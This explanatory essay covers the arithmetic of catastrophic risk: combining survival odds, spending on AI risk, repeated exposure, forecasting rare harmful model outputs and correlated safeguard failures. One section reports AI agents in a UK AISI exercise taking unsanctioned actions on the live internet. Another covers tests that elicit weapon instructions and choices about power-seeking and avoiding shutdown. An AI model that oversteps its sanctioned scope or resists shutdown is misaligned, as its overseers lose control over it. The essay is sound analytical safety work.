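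People can easily underestimate how much the starting chance of survival matters. In an example from the paper, humanity faces one catastrophe with a 4% chance of survival and another with a 40% chance. Raising the first chance by 5 points, to 9%, does more good than raising the second by 40 points, to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is 3.6% (9% × 40%) in the first case and 3.2% (4% × 80%) in the second.

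Participants departed from the best solution in two ways. They spread the money too evenly, and they paid too little attention to the chance of survival. On a measure of evenness for which three equal shares would score 1.10, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. (The researchers seem to have scored the average allocation for each problem. Averaging people who lean in different directions would make the result look more even than their individual choices were.)

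The second finding comes from a simple model of how people might decide, which gives one weight to the starting chance of surviving a hazard and another to how much money improves that chance. Weights of 3.63 and 2.98 reproduce the best allocations, while weights of 0.97 and 2.39 reproduce what participants did. Participants came fairly close on the effect of money, but gave the starting chance of survival about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Elga and colleagues also checked whether participants had misread the task and were trying to maximise the sum of the survival chances instead of the product. Someone doing that would put all the money on the hazard where it helps most, which doesn't match the data.

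Perhaps people were put off by having to turn chances of disaster into chances of survival. That would be easy to fix, so the researchers tried three versions of the task:

- the original, which described how far the money would lower the chance of each disaster
- one that described how far the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster
- one that also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance

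Neither new version helped. The third version contained nearly all the information needed for the best answer, but 59% of the people who tried it failed a check question, compared with about one in three for the other two versions. Those who passed still allocated the money badly.

The paper's conclusion that the wording made almost no difference is less certain. One of the tests behind it compared average shares between versions, but three shares of a budget always average one third, so the test could not have found a difference. The fitted weight on the chance of survival fell from 0.97 in the original version to 0.34 and 0.40 in the new ones, so emphasising survival may have made people pay less attention to it.

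Elga and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers a few complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, rather than a list of projects, each with its own risk reduction per dollar. This seems sensible because whoever prepares the options does the multiplication, but none of the experiments tested it. The participants were also members of the public, and officials who allocate such budgets might do better. In the experiments, the second $50 million always achieved as much as the first, which Elga and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

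When Elga presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that the real risks are too low for any of this to matter. The disasters in the paper's illustrated example had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. If every risk is at most 10%, the reader argued, one can simply add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed, noting that Ord makes a similar point about risks close to zero in his appendix, and worked out two cases. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one hazard and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the increase is worth about 24% more.

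I think the objection succeeds against the more striking half of the result, because neglecting the starting chance of survival is a serious mistake only for someone who thinks at least one hazard is likely to strike. But spreading money evenly could do damage at any level of risk. If the risks are small and each dollar works as well as the last, all the money should go to the project with the largest reduction per dollar. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread it, but not necessarily evenly.

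### How much present lives justify

None of these rules gives the size of the budget. Economists usually estimate it from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety regulations, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head, without counting any benefit to future generations.

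Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model on this reasoning. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction from AI, which comes due in about ten years. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they consumed it. In Jones's model this means that

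safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With figures Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

The full model starts with a 1% risk, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a year's GDP would halve the rest. The price per nine is again fixed, but it applies only to the removable part of the risk, where each nine costs about 3.3 years' GDP. Even at that price, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time changes the optimal spending greatly.

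| Assumption changed | Recommended spending per year (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

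Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, more than $310 billion a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP responding to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

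The large spending recommendations don't seem to follow from Jones's own figures. In the main scenario, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of what it costs. Yet the recommended spending is about 1.6 years' GDP over the decade. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the calculation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

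If the calculation counts the cost of all ten years and nothing else changes, the recommended spending in the main scenario falls to zero. But with a starting risk of 5%, the lower of two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the recommended spending is still about 8% of GDP a year after the correction.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large figure using a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they estimate that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of around 1%. But that estimate is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no available measure can guarantee.

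Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures that the US government could actually buy, and apply the cost-benefit test that it already uses for road safety and pollution. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their list includes vaccines, protective equipment, the pathogen-monitoring network, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

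1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the government's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. People already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which still exceeds the $400 billion cost. Nearly every assumption in the calculation is cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If the calculation uses that figure, values a life at $11.8 million and applies a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

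They do not derive the figure of 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The programme's benefits would still cover its costs if the true figure were 0.06 percentage points, but not if it were much lower.

Shulman and Thornley differ most from Jones on how much risk the money would remove. Their $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's US GDP. In Jones's main scenario, spending that much would lower the risk by only 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. The comparison is rough, because Jones considers AI alone and they consider three hazards. But if spending reduced risk as little as Jones supposes, their programme would fail its test. Jones's curve, in turn, would badly understate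 the effect of the first few hundred billion dollars if Shulman and Thornley's assumption were right.

A set of measures can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of them would fail it on their own. About $300 billion of the costs Shulman and Thornley itemise is for protection against pandemics, while AI safety and nuclear risk get up to $10 billion each. The pandemic measures could fail the test while the AI research passed easily, or the reverse, so each part needs its own estimate. At Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worth the cost if it had about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe this decade.

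## What happens to a small failure probability when the exposure is repeated?

The invented system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any one year, which is its period risk. Its cumulative risk is the chance of at least one disaster over all the years it runs. Adding up the yearly risks overstates the cumulative risk, because the sum reaches 100% after a century and an impossible 200% after two.

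As with separate hazards, the chances of safety multiply instead. If the years are independent, the system has a 99% chance of getting through the first year, a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of getting through two, and a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or 36.6%, of getting through a hundred. The chance of at least one disaster in a century is therefore 63.4%. In general, if p is the failure probability per exposure and N is the number of exposures,

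cumulative failure probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When N × p is small, this is very close to N × p, and taking minus the base-ten logarithm of that gives a rule of thumb:

cumulative nines ≈ nines per exposure − log₁₀ N.

Every tenfold increase in exposure therefore removes one nine. A device with six nines of safety per use has 6 − 3 = 3 nines over a thousand uses, which is a failure probability of about 0.1% (more precisely, 0.09995%).

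The rule works less well for the invented system over long periods.

| Years | Chance of at least one disaster | Nines, exactly | Nines, by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.06 | −0.30 |

The number of nines can't be negative, because that would mean a failure probability above 100%. The rule always overestimates the probability of failure, but only by about 5% when N × p is 0.1.

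To keep the risk over a century to 1%, the operators would need a yearly risk of about 0.01%, or four nines a year instead of two.

If each exposure has a probability p of failure, the average wait for a first failure is 1/p exposures, or 100 years at 1% a year. The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% sooner, after 69 years, because a few very long waits pull up the average.

If disasters can recur, expected loss can be calculated without the new formula by multiplying the annual figure by the number of years. At 10,000 expected deaths a year, the total over a hundred years is one million. More than a third of centuries would pass without a disaster, while 37% would have one, 18% two and 8% more than two. If the operators would scrap the system after its first disaster, no more could follow, and the expected deaths would fall to 634,000.

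### When the same people always fail

All of this assumes that the exposures are independent. Tao illustrates the exception with a workforce in which most people have learned to do a task without ever failing, while the rest are untrained and always fail. If 10% are untrained, a manager who picks a worker at random has one nine of safety against failure. If that same worker does the task ten times, the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one failure, but the true figure is still 10%, because the worker either fails every time or never fails.

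If the manager picks a new worker at random for each of the ten tasks, the formula applies and the risk of at least one failure is 65%. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, though with a single worker it comes from a 10% chance of ten failures. The difference therefore matters to a planner who needs to avoid even a single failure, but not to one who cares only about the expected number.

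Many real cases fall in between. Suppose engineers can't tell whether the invented system has a design flaw that would create a 2% chance of disaster each year. Without the flaw, there is no risk. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the risk in the first year is 1%, as before. But the risk over a century is only 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the system has no flaw.

### Billions of messages a day

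People now use AI systems so much that even a tiny failure probability per use can produce failures every day. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. ChatGPT had 100 million in November 2023. If each user is as active as before, that twelvefold growth alone reduces safety by 1.1 nines.

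The number of messages matters more than the number of users. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users. At the same rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. That may be too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

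At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would have an average of 2,500 failures a day with six nines of safety per message. Reducing the average to one a day would take 9.4 nines. If failures were independent, a 99% chance of a whole year without a failure would take about 14 nines per message.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to find

Developers can't send billions of messages to a model before releasing it. A typical test uses hundreds or thousands of messages, so a model can pass and then fail soon after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. (This Jones is not the economist who modelled spending on AI risk.) Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic.

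A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. Many queries that seem never to produce the behaviour have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

The repetition formula still works when queries differ, provided p is the average elicitation probability. But a few rare queries can account for nearly all of that average. Suppose one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and the others have none. A test of 100 queries has a 99% chance of including no dangerous query, in which case p will appear to be zero. Among 100,000 queries from users, about ten will be dangerous, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

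To estimate what a small test misses, Jones and colleagues look at how quickly the elicitation probabilities rise towards the top of the range:

1. They measure the elicitation probability, p, of each query in the test.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
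4. They extend the line to much smaller shares, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight-line relationship comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The relationship holds for many distributions but not all.

The worst case can grow quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four, and the straight line implies that it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of 1 in 100, and the most dangerous of 100,000 a probability of 1 in 10.

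In the main experiments, a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to get instructions for making it. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most cases, this was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings of the same information.

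Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings. The average error was 1.7 nines, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 nines for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest ten. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time and the new one 34% of the time. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

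Some of the forecasts behind those averages were very bad. If 72% of the errors were below one nine and the average was 1.7 nines, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 nines, a factor of about 3,000. A developer could not know in advance which kind of forecast they had.

The team also forecast the chance that at least one answer would be harmful if the model answered each query once. For up to 500,000 queries, forecasts based on a test of 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 nines on average. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer, so a developer who checks only the worst query can miss the risk that comes from the number of queries.

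Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, the researchers sampled complete answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce that information more than half the time. In the other, they gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when the small test had not already turned up a likely bad choice, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model that picks a bad option in a multiple-choice question might behave differently when it can act.

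The forecasts reached at most three powers of ten beyond the test. Going from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT messages would mean extrapolating by 6.4 powers of ten. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic to me, because the distance more than doubles and they had no data at that scale to check the forecasts. They also assume that users' queries resemble those in the test, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when one fails. Repeating the forecast after release, with recent queries, would help with both problems.

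### Measured failure rates in 2026

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) took unsanctioned action on the live internet. That is a failure rate of 8.2%, or 1.1 nines of safety per run.

The conditions made failure more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to use the open internet only for what the task needed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also implied that the agent couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

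The average also combines seven very different models. The table shows the two that took unsanctioned actions separately, and adds the rate of similar incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations.

| | Runs | Runs with an incident | Nines per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 1.1 |
| AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 0.7 |
| AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1.5 |
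| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | unknown |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 4.4 |

AISI's average would have been lower if it had tested more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the other models, even with no change to any model. 44 runs are far too few to show that the five models with no incidents are safe. Most of Anthropic's test environments had no internet connection, so the gap of 3.3 nines between AISI and Anthropic doesn't show that one organisation is more careful. Anthropic's 4.4 nines per run were still too few to make an incident unlikely across 141,006 runs, because repeating the exposure that many times subtracts 5.1 nines.

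Putting AISI's rate into the repetition formula would not reliably estimate the chance of an incident in the next hundred runs. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but AISI found that earlier runs could influence later ones. AISI is also tightening its controls on internet access, so the past rate may not apply to future runs.

The rates also don't measure expected loss. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from the failures, so one run in 12 is not the rate of catastrophes. Frequent failures are usually minor, and counting them is little help in assessing the rare ones that could kill many people.

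Suppose one chatbot answer in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs somebody ten cents, and one in a trillion leads to a disaster that kills a million people. At 2.5 billion answers a day, the mistakes would cost $250,000 a day. The disaster would happen about once every 400 days on average, and at $10 million a life, its expected cost would be $25 billion a day. The mistakes are a billion times as frequent, but a developer who eliminated all of them would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.001%, even though the product would be much better.

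### Safer systems that people use more

A safeguard can change how much people use a system as well as how often it fails. By the rule of thumb,

change in cumulative nines = nines gained per use − log₁₀(growth in use).

If a safeguard adds one nine per use and people respond by using the system ten times as much, the two effects cancel. If use only triples, there is still a net gain of about half a nine.

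Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave free users a new default model, which made 62% fewer factual errors than an earlier one in OpenAI's own tests, and was lifting the limit on their text messages. An improvement of that size adds 0.42 nines per answer, but if users sent 2.6 times as many messages, the expected number of errors would return to its earlier level. Nobody has shown that the better accuracy caused any growth in use, and growth that would have happened anyway shouldn't count against the improvement.

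If people use a system ten times as much because each use is ten times safer, the expected number of failures stays the same, but they get ten times the benefit. That is clearly an improvement when the failures are factual errors. It is less reassuring when a failure would be a catastrophe, because the extra benefits would have to justify a total risk that the safeguard has not reduced.

### A climb to Armageddon

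Safeguards could make things worse if they delay failure until AI systems are powerful enough to do more harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025). They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't save her. Refusing would be kinder, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her.

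For AI, the argument has four premises:

- a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to occur
- the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go
- safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure
- we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse

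If all four are true, we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. For example, the argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous.

Reducing the yearly chance of failure can increase expected deaths if later failures would kill more people. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of failing each year, and the first failure would kill 100,000 people if it happened in year one, 200,000 in year two, and another 100,000 for each year after that. The average wait is ten years, so the first failure kills one million people on average. A safeguard that halves the yearly chance to 5% doubles the average wait to 20 years and raises the expected deaths to two million.

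But suppose everyone stops using the system after ten years. The expected deaths during that time are then 303,000 without the safeguard and 204,000 with it. In this example, the safeguard does harm only if the climb continues for at least about 25 years. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain.

The people Cappelen and colleagues call optimists reject that premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. If the yearly chance of failure started at 10% and halved every year, for example, the chance of never failing would be 81%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that safety, unlike destruction, needs precision, and that even if the two were evenly matched, a brief lapse could be disastrous. If the yearly risk can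 never fall below some minimum above zero, failure is eventually certain. However, with a yearly risk of one in a thousand, the average wait would be a thousand years, and people might stop building more powerful systems long before then.

Others accept that failure is coming but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to release. They doubt that such measures would be reliable enough against a final catastrophe, and they warn that some would also delay failure. They concede that a measure that both prevents falls and softens them, like handles fixed to the rock, could be a good idea even if the climber gets higher.

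A third group of replies is that a policy shouldn't be judged by the first failure alone. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly but reduces total deaths by 2,000, so we should save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but argue that AI is different because no later catastrophe is certain and an early accident might make later ones less likely. They also suggest that AI which seems safe could attract more funding, speed up progress and bring the final catastrophe forward. These effects are possible, but the paper has no data on how often they happen, and safeguards that slow progress would delay the final catastrophe instead.

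The worry that a later failure would be worse also weakens once a failure would kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues note that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that could be fatal. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, since enslaving and torturing humanity could be worse than killing it. For someone who thinks extinction is the worst outcome and that today's systems could already cause it, delay is a gain because a later failure could be no worse.

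On a forum page with the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one reader objected that the climbing example fits badly with a pause in AI development, the central measure many people argue for. The objection is right about the third premise, because a pause stops the climb, keeping AI from becoming more powerful before it fails. It is less damaging to the conclusion, since the paper lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow.

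## How much protection is left when safeguards fail together?

Adding up nines gives the right total only when safeguards fail independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten provide ten nines of protection, but if all ten share a weakness, they may provide only one or two. A planner therefore needs to know how often the safeguards fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

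### An alarm and a shutdown switch

Suppose the invented system has an alarm and an automatic shutdown switch, and each fails in 100 of every 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in ten, so the pair provides two nines of protection. If the same weakness causes every failure, both fail in the same 100 emergencies, and the pair provides one nine, the same as either device alone.

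Most real pairs probably lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe how far failures coincide with a correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 for independent failures, positive for failures that tend to coincide, and negative for failures that tend to happen on different occasions. If the safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

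If the safeguards fail independently, the probability that both fail is p₁p₂. The rest of the formula, the covariance, corrects this for failures that coincide more or less often than independent failures would. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) splits the probability that two programs both fail into the same two parts. When both safeguards fail with the same probability p, the formula simplifies to p² + ρp(1 − p).

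| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Nines | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.0 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.7 | 0.109% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.3 | 0.505% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 1% | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the less reliable pair loses 0.3 nines, but the more reliable pair loses a whole nine. This is because once the alarm has failed, the switch fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which can't be lower than ρ. So at this correlation, adding the switch to an equally reliable alarm gains at most one nine, however good the two devices are.

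Correlations are harder to interpret when the safeguards fail at different rates. Suppose the alarm fails 10% of the time and the switch 1%, and the switch never fails unless the alarm does too. They then fail together 1% of the time, so the alarm adds no protection beyond what the switch provides. Yet the correlation is only 0.3, which seems mild but is the highest possible at these failure rates.

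For three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs of failures don't determine the chance that all of them fail. Engineers often avoid this problem by modelling the shared cause of failure directly.

### One cause that defeats them all

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause, the basic reason for the failure, from the coupling factor, whatever exposes several components to that cause. In one of their examples, two pressure sensors share a tap, so neither detects high pressure if solids plug it. Sensors on separate taps could still fail together if the same technician miscalibrated both. Other coupling factors include shared software, procedures and location.

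The usual way to put a number on this is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two identical components fails with probability p when someone needs it,

chance that both fail ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp.

The squared term covers separate failures that coincide, and βp covers the common cause. With p at 1% and β at 5%, the chance that both components fail is about 0.059%, or 3.2 nines instead of the four that independent failures would give. The common cause accounts for 85% of that chance, although it causes only 5% of each component's failures. Rausand and Lundteigen give a version of the formula that also averages over the time between inspections.

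β is hard to choose. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives a value between 1% and 10% for sensors. For two sensors that each fail 1% of the time, a β of 1% means 3.7 nines of protection, while a β of 10% means 3.0. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, can give any value from about 0.1% to 30%.

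The same reasoning applies to the stack of ten safeguards. Suppose each fails one time in ten for reasons of its own, and 1% of the time a power cut disables all ten. Then

chance that all ten fail = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0100000001.

| Number of safeguards | Nines without the power cut | Nines with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.996 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.000 |
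| 11 | 11 | 2.000 |

Three safeguards give the operators nearly as much protection as ten would, and an eleventh adds about four billionths of a nine. No number of safeguards can raise the protection above two nines while the power cut remains possible.

In the invented system, the ten safeguards lower expected deaths from 10,000 a year to 100, and almost all of those 100 come from the power cut. An eleventh safeguard would prevent about one expected death every million years. A backup generator that halved the chance of losing power would prevent 50 expected deaths a year.

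The safeguards in this example don't have to be unusually alike. Each one fails 10.9% of the time in total, and the power cut causes only about an eleventh of those failures, a beta of 9%. That is within the standard's range for sensors, but it still reduces the stack's protection from ten nines to two.

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause defeats every component, which can be too pessimistic. A safeguard that runs on batteries might survive a power cut that disables the others, and it would then add far more protection than you would expect from its failure rate.

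### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by keeping programmers apart. In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same job without consulting each other, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a few mediocre ones could make a very reliable system.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests.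 They then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the results with those of another program that they had already checked extensively.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

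The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher probably didn't cause them, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the specification had. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures coincided with failures of the less reliable program. Although the overlap was as large as it could be, the correlation was only 0.4.

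Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and no program was longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude only that the assumption of independence failed for this one problem. They advise against relying on N-version programming where lives are at stake until there is more evidence.

The experiment also gives some support to the method it is famous for undermining. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, so diversity added about one nine of reliability. But some groups of three did worse than some single programs, so someone who built just one group could not count on getting the average improvement.

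Keeping teams apart can also weaken another safeguard. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately written programs in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch errors in the requirements.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

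Programmers who never meet can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics in 1985, and Littlewood and colleagues explain it.

Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program ever fails on them. On the remaining 1%, each program has an even chance of failing, independently of the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so a second program has an even chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0025% we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

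In general, call an input's difficulty the chance that a newly written program will fail on it. Then

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart can't remove it. In Littlewood and colleagues' example, with five possible inputs, a program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.0034% if their failures were independent.

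Hard inputs weaken a stack less than a power cut that disables everything. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, each added program still has a 50% chance of handling a hard input, so it adds 0.3 nines. That is far less than the 2.3 nines it would add if the programs failed independently, but the gain doesn't shrink to zero as the stack grows.

Varying the methods can help more than adding teams. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programmers who use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard with one method may be easier with another. The covariance between the two sets of difficulties replaces the variance, and if the methods are equally reliable on average, it is no larger than the variance and usually smaller. It could be negative, which would make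 the pair safer than two programs that fail independently, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

They also warn that this result doesn't carry over to majority votes. When two of three programs must be right, three different methods do worse than one method used three times in some constructed cases. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on whether one working safeguard is enough to prevent the disaster.

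### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program. Developers also use one model to check another's work. Both practices are less useful if the models make the same mistakes.

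Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in three sets of data:

- 349 models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, each answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions
- 71 models from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, each answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions
- 20 models, each rating 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description

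When two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged across all pairs, compared with 33% for models that pick wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

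These percentages describe which wrong answers two models choose when both fail. The formula for joint failure requires the rate at which both fail, so the percentages don't give the number of nines a pair of models has. They matter most to anyone who treats agreement as confirmation, because a user can at least see that something is wrong when two models give different wrong answers, but not when they give the same one.

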